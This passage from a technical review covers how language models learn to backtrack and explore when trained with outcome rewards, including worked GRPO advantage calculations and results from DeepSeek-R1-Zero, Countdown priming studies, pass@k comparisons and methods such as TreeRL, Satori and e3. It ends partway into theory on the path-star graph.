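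Tripling the number of passes over the failed branches improved the quality of the backtracks on mixed Sudoku but usually lowered the solve rate of the iteratively trained models. The solve rate of the fresh copies did not drop. A model can evidently learn where to return without getting better at choosing what to do next, and too much emphasis on where to return may make those choices worse.

### Small models and exact checkers

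Both methods have so far worked on small models and on puzzles with exact rules. Pyligent needs a validator to label every failure during training, and Self-Backtracking needs known solutions to build its examples. Each action also follows a fixed format, such as one arithmetic operation or one new digit in a grid. In ordinary mathematical prose, it is much harder to tell where a step begins, whether it is wrong, and which earlier step is still sound.

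One experiment with Pyligent added a written explanation to each Sudoku step. Pyligent still beat gold-path training on the mixed puzzles, by 58% to 31%, but both scores were lower than without explanations. The validator checked only the grids, so the training data could include a correct digit with a bad explanation.

Cutting the text does work with larger models and open-ended problems. In *Free()*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained an add-on that pauses a reasoning model every 5,000 tokens and deletes passages it no longer needs. They kept a deletion in the training data only if the model did at least as well after it, judged over eight continuations. Average accuracy on six hard benchmarks, mostly mathematics competitions, rose from 44.2% to 48.1% for Qwen3-8B and from 69.2% to 70.5% for the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3. Prompting the larger model to prune its own text, without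 the add-on, lowered its accuracy by 1.7 points, so the training mattered. However, the add-on removes any redundant text, and the model then continues from the end of what remains. It doesn't learn to return to a chosen earlier decision and try something else.

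## Reinforcement learning with outcome rewards

In the methods described so far, developers decide in advance what backtracking should look like and put examples of it into the training text. RLVR can work without such examples, but whether it strengthens backtracking depends largely on what the model does before this training.

### The GRPO update

For each problem, GRPO (group relative policy optimization) draws a group of attempts from the current model and gives each attempt a reward r, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The advantage of attempt i is

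A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training raises the probability of every token in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it in attempts with a negative one. GRPO uses the group's mean reward where methods such as PPO use a critic's prediction, so it doesn't need a second network.

In full, training maximises the average over the group of

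min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i),

where ρ_i is the attempt's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. The clip function limits ρ_i to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, which removes the incentive for very large changes. Many versions also subtract a penalty for moving too far from a reference copy of the model.

If two of eight attempts at a Countdown problem are correct, the mean reward is 0.25. Subtracting it leaves 0.75 for each correct attempt and −0.25 for each wrong one. Dividing by the standard deviation, √(0.25 × 0.75) or about 0.43, gives advantages of about 1.73 and −0.58. Each correct attempt gets three times the weight of a wrong one, but there are three times as many wrong ones, so the advantages add up to zero.

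| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success therefore has more influence than a common one. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (Woodward, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for small updates, the GRPO objective combines self-training, which is fine-tuning on the model's own correct attempts, with a term that makes wrong attempts less likely.

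### How a reward for the answer can strengthen backtracking

The worked example shows how a reward for the answer alone can favour backtracking. Suppose three of the eight attempts backtrack, both correct ones and one wrong one. Before the division by the standard deviation, their advantages add up to 0.75 + 0.75 − 0.25 = 1.25. The advantages of the five attempts that never backtrack add up to −1.25, so the update makes backtracking more likely overall.

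For any behaviour that occurs in n attempts of a group, the sum is

n × (success rate of those attempts − success rate of the whole group).

If four attempts backtrack and one of them is correct, their success rate is 25%, the same as the group's, so the sum is zero. Training reinforces backtracking only when the attempts that use it succeed more often than the group as a whole. The formula is a simplification because it treats all backtracking alike, while a model can learn to backtrack in some situations and not in others.

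The update also gives every part of a successful attempt the same credit, whether or not it helped. If the model tries a bad branch, backtracks and then finds the answer, the bad branch gets the same positive advantage as the backtracking. This misplaced credit averages out over many groups, because attempts that begin with a bad branch succeed less often than those that begin with a good one. Outcome rewards can therefore train a model both to recover better from mistakes and to make fewer of them.

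When all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. If the model solves a problem in 10% of attempts, a group of eight contains at least one success 57% of the time, compared with 0.8% of the time if it solves the problem once in 1,000 attempts.

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured pass@8 for several base models (models with only general pretraining) before applying reinforcement learning to any of them. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) finds that reinforcement learning on a base model fails if the training problems are too hard for the model to explore.

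### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), later published in *Nature*, provides the best-known evidence that reflection can grow without search examples. To train R1-Zero, the developers applied GRPO directly to the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base. They skipped SFT because they suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model could discover. They prompted the model to reason before answering and rewarded it only for correct answers and for following the required format. Each training step used 16 attempts at each of 32 problems.

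Over 10,400 training steps, single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. On the hardest problems in the MATH dataset, it rose from about 55% to 90%. The chains grew steadily longer, and the model checked its work and tried alternatives more often. The developers counted ten words that suggest reflection, including "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found five to seven times as many as at the start. The word "wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000.

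In a famous attempt from the middle of training, the model had to add up the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x. It squared both sides twice, reached a fourth-degree equation, and then wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then went back to the original equation.

The number of reflective words may have risen partly because the chains grew longer. A longer text will contain more of almost any word, and the list included the common words "but" and "however". The developers also doubled the maximum length of an attempt at step 8,200, from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and report that accuracy and length both jumped as a result. The surge in "wait" came at about the same time, so the new limit may have contributed to it.

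R1-Zero's chains were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore began training the main R1 model with SFT on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning.

### Reflection in the base model

Liu and colleagues tested whether R1-Zero's self-reflection originated in reinforcement learning by giving 500 MATH questions to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. The base model already wrote things like "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." Nearly all the other base models they examined also showed some self-reflection. R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, so reinforcement learning strengthened an existing habit.

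They also tested whether responses with reflection were more often correct. They took questions on which R1-Zero had reflected in at least one of eight attempts, drew 100 responses to each, and compared the responses with reflection to those without. On nearly half of the questions, the responses with reflection were no more accurate. Comparing responses to the same question is fairer than comparing responses to different ones, but it doesn't settle whether reflection helps, because the model may reflect mainly when an attempt is already going badly.

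Growing length is also weaker evidence of reflection than it seems, because many implementations of GRPO divide each attempt's contribution by its number of tokens. In the worked example, a wrong attempt of 4,000 tokens is then penalised a quarter as much per token as one of 1,000 tokens, so training favours long wrong answers over short ones. Liu and colleagues removed this division and the division by the standard deviation, and called the result Dr. GRPO. In their experiments, Dr. GRPO made wrong answers much shorter without lowering accuracy.

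This bias can't easily explain all the growth in R1-Zero's chains. Among correct answers, it should favour short ones, but R1-Zero's correct answers averaged 4,965 characters, eight times the base model's 621. Wrong answers grew by the same factor. Some of the extra length of the correct answers may reflect the harder questions that only R1-Zero could solve.

Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word "wait" through the training of many open models. They examined 18 reinforcement learning runs that started from base models without the word. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 points, but in 17 of the runs "wait" remained below 0.05 uses per 1,000 tokens. One of these models, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, improved from 10.8% to 91.4%, though its starting score was low partly because of the prompt format. It wrote "wait" only four times in 2.4 million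 tokens. Other typical openings, such as "hold on" and "let me check", did not replace "wait".

In most cases the word "wait" came from training data. In the open model OLMo-3, it was nearly absent after the first stage of pretraining but appeared about four times per 1,000 tokens after a second stage that included reasoning chains. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate from 5.1 to 12.7. A different GRPO setup starting from the same model didn't raise it. Kou and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 512 solutions full of "wait" and then applied reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%, and the word disappeared.

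These are counts of a word, and a model can backtrack without using it. In a more direct test, the researchers gave OLMo-3 partial solutions, some correct and some with a planted arithmetic error, and recorded whether it wrote "wait" within the next two sentences. Reinforcement learning raised the rate from 47.1% to 73.7% after an error, and from 19.9% to 25.4% after correct steps. The model became better at reacting to errors, although it also raised more false alarms. In this case, reinforcement learning seems to have improved a behaviour the model had already learned.

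### Qwen and Llama on Countdown

If reinforcement learning mainly builds on existing habits, models with different habits should benefit differently from the same training. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy et al., 2025) tested this with two base models of about the same size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Both were trained on Countdown with PPO for 250 steps, using four attempts per problem.

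Both models started with low accuracy. Around step 30, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate, and it finished at about 60%, compared with 30% for Llama. Late in training, Qwen stopped commenting on failed attempts and just tried one combination after another, so a count of reflective words would have missed much of its search.

To explain the difference, the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to count four behaviours in the models' answers. The examples below are invented and use the problem of making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4.

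| Behaviour | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking a result | "30 + 4 − 3 is 31, so this misses the target." |
| Backtracking | Giving up an approach that fails | "Adding 25 and 30 gives too much. Let me subtract instead." |
| Subgoal setting | Choosing an intermediate target | "First I'll make a small number from 25 and 30." |
| Backward chaining | Working back from the goal | "32 is 8 × 4, so I need 8 from the other three numbers." |

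Before reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four behaviours more often than Llama did. It also showed them more often than Llama-3.1-70B, which is more than 20 times its size but still backtracked infrequently. As Qwen improved during training, it verified and backtracked more, while Llama continued to do little of either.

This is only a correlation between two models that differ in many other ways, so the researchers changed the behaviours directly. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions with specified behaviours, fine-tuned the models on these solutions (a step they call *priming*), and then ran the same reinforcement learning. Five of the datasets contained backtracking, either alone, with one of the other three behaviours, or with all three. Two control datasets contained no reasoning. One had empty chains, and the other had chains of placeholder tokens as long as the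 chains with all four behaviours.

After priming with backtracking, Llama improved about as much as Qwen or more. After priming with either control, it reached only 30–35%, about the same as without priming, so longer output alone was not enough to produce the improvement. Priming with empty chains worsened Qwen's performance, and Qwen stopped exploring the behaviours it had shown before.

When the priming data contained all four behaviours, reinforcement learning increased backtracking and verification and reduced subgoal setting and backward chaining. This fits the update rule, under which a behaviour spreads only if the attempts that contain it do better than the rest. Subgoal setting and backward chaining did persist when the priming data paired either of them with backtracking alone.

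Llama primed on solutions that showed all four behaviours but ended in wrong answers did just as well after reinforcement learning as Llama primed on correct solutions. This is probably because priming gives the model the habit of trying, checking and going back, and the checker then selects the attempts in which this habit leads to a correct answer.

Since all five behavioural datasets contained backtracking, the experiment can't show whether another behaviour, such as verification, would have been enough by itself. The priming data and the test also used the same puzzle, Countdown, so Llama might have learned something specific to it.

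In a second experiment, Gandhi and colleagues searched OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, for documents that showed the four behaviours, which were uncommon. They built one dataset from these documents and another from documents with almost none of the behaviours. Qwen-2.5-32B rewrote both in the same question-and-reasoning format, with 8.3 million tokens in each. After further pretraining on the first set, Llama improved on Countdown about as much as Qwen had. The second set brought little benefit, so the gain didn't come just from training on more mathematics.

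### How many backtracks the examples should contain

In *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied how much backtracking was in the *warm-up* data, the examples used for SFT before reinforcement learning. They used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and eight kinds of puzzle: Countdown, Sudoku, Arc 1D (finding the rule that transforms a row of cells), geometry, rotating a coloured cube, finding rules for lists, zebra puzzles (logic puzzles about who lives where) and self-referential statements.

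The first experiments used short chains with little backtracking, taken from models that had already gone through reinforcement learning on the same task. Warming up on the correct chains improved the final result on six of the eight tasks, all except Countdown and Sudoku, the two that most resemble a classic search problem. On Sudoku, training made no progress either with these chains or without any warm-up, an example of the problem of groups without successes. The reward stayed at 0.1, which the model earned for putting its answer in the right format.

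For three tasks, the researchers then used a program to write the warm-up chains. For Countdown and Sudoku, the program started from the correct path in a depth-first search tree and inserted a chosen number of wrong branches, each followed by backtracking. For Arc 1D, it inserted wrong transformation rules.

| Task | Accuracy before training | Best number of backtracks | Final accuracy with that number | Final accuracy with none |
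|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arc 1D | 1.8% | 0 | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| Countdown | 0.4% | 1 | 69.7% | 38.9% |
| Sudoku | 0% | 5 | 28.9% | 14.4% |

Cai and colleagues conclude that harder problems with larger search spaces need more backtracks in the warm-up data. This makes sense, since Arc 1D requires choosing from a small set of rules, while a Sudoku grid with 30 to 60 empty cells allows a huge number of combinations. However, the conclusion is based on only three tasks, which differ in more than difficulty. The Sudoku results are also irregular, since training broke down with one backtrack and with ten but worked to some extent with none. Unstable training may therefore explain part of the result. Varying how many numbers each Countdown problem contains would test the effect of difficulty more cleanly.

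The Countdown result is striking because a single backtrack is very little compared with the searches in Stream of Search. A few examples of backtracking may be enough when reinforcement learning follows, because the model can then learn how much to search.

The researchers also tested the effect of wrong answers in the warm-up chains. They collected Countdown chains from the reasoning model QwQ-32B and sorted them into groups with correct answers, wrong answers and no readable answer. Models warmed up on each group ended with similar rewards after reinforcement learning, and all did slightly better than a model without warm-up. This agrees with the result for Llama. With the models' own short chains, wrong answers also had much the same effect as correct ones on seven of the eight tasks.

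The chains do have to match their problems. When the researchers paired each problem with a chain written for a different one, the trained models scored 0% on all three tasks, even though these chains had the same form and number of backtracks as the best ones. A model that has learned to work with numbers from another problem will almost never reach the right answer, so reinforcement learning has no successes to strengthen.

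### Backtracking more on successful attempts

The models in these experiments backtracked little before training. Woodward and colleagues instead studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had learned from R1's chains and already backtracked a great deal. They trained it with GRPO on problems in quantum field theory. The model had to turn its result into a short program, and it earned a reward of 1 only if the program passed every test. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same model on correct chains from the stronger Qwen3-30B-A3B.

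To count backtracks, they searched for 13 kinds of phrase that signal a correction, such as "Let me recalculate", in 8,000 attempts per model.

| | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 39.4% | 54.1% | 58.4% |
| Backtracks per attempt | 24.2 | 23.9 | 14.4 |
| On correct attempts | 12.9 | 20.6 | 10.4 |
| On wrong attempts | 31.4 | 27.7 | 19.9 |

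Reinforcement learning hardly changed the average amount of backtracking, but successful attempts now contained more of it and failed attempts less. Woodward and colleagues suggest that the model had shifted its effort towards problems it could solve.

The shift could also be partly due to the trained model solving harder problems, which take more backtracking, but this is unlikely to explain all of it. If the attempts that would have succeeded anyway still averaged 12.9 backtracks, the additional successes would need to average about 41 to bring the overall average to 20.6. The original model's failed attempts averaged only 31.4. Comparing attempts at the same problem before and after training would give a clearer answer.

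SFT reduced backtracking by 40% and still gave the highest accuracy on these problems. On problems adapted from physics papers, reinforcement learning did better, scoring 25.0% to SFT's 19.5%. The two models differed in many other ways, so the amount of backtracking may not explain the difference in accuracy. But the average number of backtracks is a poor measure of how well a model reasons.

### What the warm-up data must contain

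The main requirement is that the model sometimes solves the training problems after the warm-up. For this, the warm-up examples must address the problem as stated, but their answers can be wrong. The evidence that wrong answers are acceptable comes from small models, mostly on Countdown, and from data in which the reasoning was still relevant to the problem.

Examples of backtracking matter most when the model rarely backtracks on its own and the task is hard to solve without it, as with Llama on Countdown. They matter less when direct solutions already succeed often enough to learn from, which may be why ASTRO's control achieved most of ASTRO's gains. Developers can check which case applies before training by sampling a group of attempts for each problem, then counting the groups that contain a success and checking whether the successful attempts ever backtrack.

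## Keeping exploration alive during reinforcement learning

As RLVR makes one kind of successful solution more likely, it makes others rarer, and a solution that the model no longer samples cannot earn a reward. The model becomes more reliable on problems it can already solve, but it may stop solving harder ones that it used to solve occasionally.

### Entropy collapse

Researchers usually track this loss of variety with *entropy*. If the model gives the possible next tokens the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy at that point in the text is

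H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …).

Four equally likely tokens have an entropy of about 1.39 (using natural logarithms). If one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy is about 0.17. *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) treats entropy as a proxy for the variety of reasoning paths a model can sample. The proxy is imperfect because a model can vary its wording without varying its approach.

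*Entropy collapse* is a steep fall in entropy during training. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces it mainly to tokens with a positive advantage, which training makes more probable. Luck adds to the effect. Suppose a model has two approaches to a problem, each with a 20% chance of success, and tries each four times in a group of eight. The chance that only one approach produces any correct answers is 48%. Training then favours that approach, so the next group contains more of it.

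Learning from wrong attempts helps maintain exploration, because when a likely token leads to failure, training moves some of its probability to the alternatives. In *e3*, Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this on Countdown by running GRPO without learning from wrong attempts. Entropy collapsed, the model tried fewer distinct equations, and its accuracy fell.

### How pass@1 can rise while pass@64 falls

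If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts is correct is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ,

and pass@k is the average of this over all the problems. To estimate it from n attempts of which c are correct, researchers commonly use 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct attempt.

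Suppose half the problems in a test are moderately difficult and half are hard. Before training, the model solves a moderately difficult problem in 40% of attempts and a hard one in 4%. Training raises the first rate to 80% but lowers the second to 0.5%.

| | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@16 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.0% | 51.1% | 74.0% | 96.3% |
| After training | 40.3% | 50.9% | 53.9% | 63.7% |

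Training nearly doubles single-attempt accuracy, but the model now misses most of the hard problems even with 64 attempts. Before training, a group of eight attempts at a hard problem contained a success only 28% of the time, so the model learned nothing about that problem from most groups, while updates from other problems kept changing the model. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that these are the kind of problems a model tends to lose the ability to solve, and proposes keeping the model close to its original behaviour on them.

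*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a real case on a smaller scale, in which training raised pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. If the test had 30 problems, that drop would be one problem.

### The dispute over what RLVR adds

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found the same crossing in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems with few attempts, but their starting models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

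Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes existing solutions more likely without adding new ones. A base model could solve almost every AIME 2024 problem that its trained version solved. The base model also gave the trained model's chains fairly high per-token probabilities, though the researchers checked this on only two problems. Lucky guesses could inflate pass@k at large k, so they also read the chains behind rare correct answers. Of 25 school mathematics problems that the base model solved in under 5% of attempts, 24 had at least one valid chain.

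Even if they are right, pass@1 could still improve considerably. Across six reinforcement learning algorithms, the trained models' pass@1 remained about 43 points below the base model's pass@256.

ProRL (2025) argued that reinforcement learning does extend what a model can solve if training runs long enough. Setlur and colleagues describe ProRL's training as prolonged and its problem set as broad. They tested the resulting model alongside one trained with their own method, e3, which teaches a model to use longer chains. The table compares each trained model with its starting model on two American competitions, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025.

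| Model | AIME pass@1 | AIME pass@32 | HMMT pass@1 | HMMT pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distill-Qwen-1.5B | 23.1% | 52.5% | 12.5% | 42.8% |
| After ProRL | 33.6% | 58.0% | 17.4% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.5% | 65.2% | 22.2% | 54.9% |
| After e3 | 43.8% | 67.2% | 24.7% | 56.1% |

Both trained models are ahead at 32 attempts, so training has not merely traded variety for reliability within that range. But every lead shrinks as k grows, and e3's 2-point lead on AIME amounts to less than one problem. These figures don't rule out either model falling behind at k = 256.

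Experiments suggest that a model can learn to solve some problems and lose the ability to solve others in the same training run. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that some became solvable within 256 attempts for the first time. More problems stopped being solvable, so overall pass@256 fell despite the gains. Restricting updates to problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

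Gains in pass@k at large k may also come early in training. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to a trillion-parameter base model. Pass@1024 rose at first and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. They call these two phases "discovery" and "sharpening". They still think pretraining sets the upper limit on what the model can do, since reinforcement learning cannot supply a proof technique that was absent from pretraining.

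*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) supports Yue and colleagues with a different kind of evidence. It finds that RLVR changes the model's output probabilities but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors. However, how a model handles arithmetic errors may differ from how it finds a new approach.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. A model gives some probability to almost any text, so with enough attempts even random tokens would eventually produce a solution, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge. If a base model solves a problem once in 2,000 attempts on average, it has a 12% chance of solving it within 256. Raising its success rate to 1% lifts that chance to 92%. One researcher could call this a new ability, because the model will now probably solve the problem within 256 attempts, while another could call it a known solution made more likely.

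Standard training often loses more rare solutions than it gains, but other training schedules can do better. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), a curriculum that accounted for what the model could currently solve often improved pass@k at both small and large k, while plain RLVR was less stable at k = 256.

### Exploration across attempts and within a chain

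A model can explore in two ways. Across attempts, it tries different approaches in different chains, which provides a wider range of chains to select from in training. Within a chain, it tries one approach after another, which helps even a user who asks for a single answer.

Setlur and colleagues use a simple model of the second kind. If each guess fails with probability f, a chain of m independent guesses fails with probability fᵐ. With f = 0.9, one guess succeeds 10% of the time and a chain of 20 guesses succeeds 88% of the time, provided the language model recognises a correct guess when it makes one. Training can improve the guesses (lower f) or teach the language model to make more of them (raise m).

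The remedies for lost exploration act on different parts of this.

| Remedy | Across training attempts | Within a chain at use |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting entropy and rare answers | Direct effect | Indirect |
| Rewarding groups by pass@k | Direct effect | Indirect |
| Branching attempts into trees | Direct effect | Indirect |
| Restarting from intermediate steps | Direct effect | Direct effect |
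| Rewarding progress | Little effect | Direct effect |
| Increasing the token budget in stages | Indirect | Direct effect |

### Protecting entropy and rare answers

A common approach is to add an entropy bonus to the training objective, so that the model keeps some probability on alternatives. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) instead orders the training problems from low to high entropy and limits changes to the tokens most at risk of collapse. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes bonuses for whole answers that have been rare so far or that add variety to the current batch.

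Entropy is hard to control. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) finds that strengthening learning on high-entropy tokens often fails to prevent collapse, because it magnifies changes in entropy. Penalties for moving away from the original model have had mixed results. Tang and colleagues trained a 104-billion-parameter model without such a penalty, and its entropy collapsed and its reward crashed. Yue and colleagues found that a small penalty left pass@1 about the same but greatly lowered pass@128. The penalty can evidently keep training stable without preserving rare solutions.

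After reinforcement learning, Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely, until its entropy matched the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

Reweighting problems during training has worked better. *CurveRL* (2026) tested this on two small Qwen3 base models and five mathematics benchmarks. In nine of the ten model-benchmark combinations, the trained model beat its base model at every k tested, up to 512 or 1,024 attempts. Models trained with GRPO fell below the base model to varying degrees. CurveRL also had the highest average pass@1, so the extra variety did not reduce single-attempt accuracy.

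### Rewarding a group of attempts

*Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) rewards attempts in groups of k. If at least one attempt in a group is correct, every attempt in that group receives the reward. A wrong attempt is therefore penalized less when another in its group succeeds, which leaves the model freer to try unusual approaches.

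The change also shifts training towards hard problems. With groups of four, a small increase in a problem's success rate p raises the expected reward by 4(1 − p)³ times that increase. The multiplier is 3.5 for a problem the model solves 4% of the time and 0.9 for one it solves 40% of the time. With ordinary rewards, the multiplier is 1 in both cases.

To save computation, the method can form many overlapping groups from one set of attempts. If two of eight attempts are correct, all the groups of four that include a given correct attempt succeed, as do 71% of those that include a given wrong attempt. The gap between correct and wrong attempts is therefore 29 percentage points, compared with 100 under the ordinary reward. In the experiments, rewarding groups made the model's outputs more varied, which in turn improved its single answers.

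### Branching attempts into trees

Independent attempts at a problem often begin almost identically, which wastes tokens. *TreeRL* (Hou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts with six complete attempts. In each one, it picks the two points where the model was least sure of the token it wrote, and has the model write two new continuations from each point. This gives 30 different attempts for about as many generated tokens as 16 independent ones.

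Unlike GRPO's uniform credit, the tree also shows which steps helped. The value V of a step is the share of attempts passing through it that end correctly, and the step's reward is

[V(step) − V(root)] + [V(step) − V(parent)],

where V(root) is the success rate of all the attempts. Suppose that 25% of all attempts succeed and that 50% of those passing through a certain step do. If one continuation of that step always succeeds, its reward is 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25. If another always fails, its reward is −0.25 − 0.5 = −0.75. Hou and colleagues then scale down the rewards of steps that many attempts share.

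Qwen-2.5-14B averaged 44.5% on six mathematics and programming benchmarks after tree-structured training and 41.6% after training with independent attempts. The gain was only 1.3 points for a stronger model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning chains. Both methods used roughly the same amount of computation to generate attempts, but the tree method trained on almost twice as many attempts per step, so it used more computation overall.

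*DeepSearch* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) uses a full Monte Carlo tree search, but only on problems that the current model usually fails. The search compares all the unfinished branches in the tree and extends the most promising one, instead of starting each round from the root. If it finds no correct answer, the model trains on the wrong path it was most confident about. The program also stores correct solutions to problems that the model still finds hard, to avoid searching for them again.

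Wu and colleagues were responding to evidence that reinforcement learning brings diminishing gains after thousands of steps. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 62.95% on mathematics benchmarks, using 5.7 times fewer GPU-hours than extended training. This suggests that, at that stage, finding better attempts can help more than adding training steps.

### Restarting from faulty steps

Tree methods branch from the model's attempts to find better ones. *Satori*, by Shen, Zeng and colleagues (2025), uses restarts to teach recovery as well. They first fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-Math-7B on 10,000 examples containing special tokens for continuing, reflecting and exploring an alternative. To prepare for reinforcement learning, they then did the following for each problem:

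1. Sample several attempts and choose one correct and one wrong.
2. Remove a random number of steps from the end of each.
3. Add the token for reflection, and store the results as new starting points.

During reinforcement learning, the model started from these points as well as from the original problems. A restart from a wrong attempt may still contain the mistake, which the model then has to find. The model received a bonus for solving the problem after such a restart and a penalty for failing after a restart from a correct attempt. The penalty discourages the model from abandoning work that was going well.

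Before reinforcement learning, reflection more often made the model's answers worse than better. Of the MATH-500 answers it changed after reflecting, only 20.6% went from wrong to right, and the rest went from right to wrong. After reinforcement learning, 61.0% went from wrong to right. On science questions outside the training data, the share rose from 40.8% to 53.5%.

Shen and colleagues also trained a control model without the reflecting and exploring actions. Satori scored 46.6% on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, and the control scored 42.7%. On AIME 2024, Satori solved six of the 30 problems and the control solved three. On the easier GSM8K, they were level. This comparison measures the effect of the whole reflection format, so it doesn't show how much the restarts contributed.

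### Rewarding progress within a chain

A reward for the final answer gives a model no reason to stop exploring when further attempts no longer help. In *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) split chains from a DeepSeek-R1 derivative into episodes at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". They then cut the chains off after different numbers of episodes and made the model answer without further reasoning. In chains with more than 40 episodes, accuracy did not rise steadily as the chain went on, and sometimes fell.

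The method adds a reward for *progress*, the change in the model's chance of answering correctly if it had to stop and answer at that point. If the chance is 20% before an episode and 60% after it, the episode's progress is 0.4. An episode can earn this reward without containing a correct answer, for example by ruling out a tempting approach, but it earns nothing if it only repeats earlier work.

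Qu and colleagues' theoretical goal is to minimise *regret*, the gap between the model's success rate and the best achievable rate, summed over the episodes. Nobody knows the best achievable rate, so they use progress as a substitute.

| Training | Average accuracy on five mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 44.9% |
| With GRPO added | 46.0% |
| With progress rewards added | 47.1% |

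The gain over the starting model is twice GRPO's, but only 2.2 points. The saving in tokens is larger, as GRPO uses about 1.5 times as many to reach the same accuracy. Simply penalising length does not have the same effect. In a related model, a length penalty lowered average accuracy from 54.5% to 50.8%, while progress rewards raised it to 55.9%.

### Increasing the token budget in stages

The token limit during training also affects how a model explores. If the limit is too low for the problem, training penalises chains that would have succeeded with more tokens, and the model learns to commit early. A very high limit makes the updates noisy. Setlur and colleagues found that training on hard problems with an 8,000-token limit shortened the model's chains and discouraged it from trying alternatives.

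Their method, e3, therefore increases difficulty and budget together. At each stage it uses the smallest reasonable budget B for which

accuracy with 2B tokens ≤ 1.2 × accuracy with B tokens.

Most chains already fit within each training budget, but doubling it may still help, so training can reward longer chains. For Qwen3-1.7B, the budget was 8,000 tokens for easy problems, then 16,000 for medium and hard ones. The model's accuracy on AIME 2025 continued to improve when it had 32,000 tokens, twice its longest training budget.

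Longer chains help only if the model can check its guesses. On Countdown, where checking an equation is much easier than finding one, Llama-3.2-3B learned to write longer searches and kept improving well beyond its training budget. When it multiplied long numbers, it could not check its work reliably, and using 16 times as many tokens raised its accuracy by at most 2 points on problems it had not yet solved. Setlur and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on multiplication chains that verified their intermediate results and repeated the reinforcement learning. This time its chains grew longer, and extra tokens improved its accuracy.

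## Theory: why correct solutions alone do not teach recovery

Correct solutions give a model no practice in recovering from a wrong choice. Theoretical work on small graphs shows how much this can hurt performance. It also shows that a model trained on correct solutions can fail to learn the one choice that matters.

### A graph with one hard choice

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, study the path-star graph, in which several equally long paths lead out from a central node. The model receives the edges in random order, together with the start and a goal at the end of one path, and has to write the path between them. A small invented example has start 7, goal 6 and these paths:

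- 7 → 2 → 9 → 3
- 7 → 4 → 1 → 6
- 7 → 8 → 5 → 0

Only the first step involves a choice. The easy way to make it is to trace the edges back from the goal through 1 and 4 to 7.

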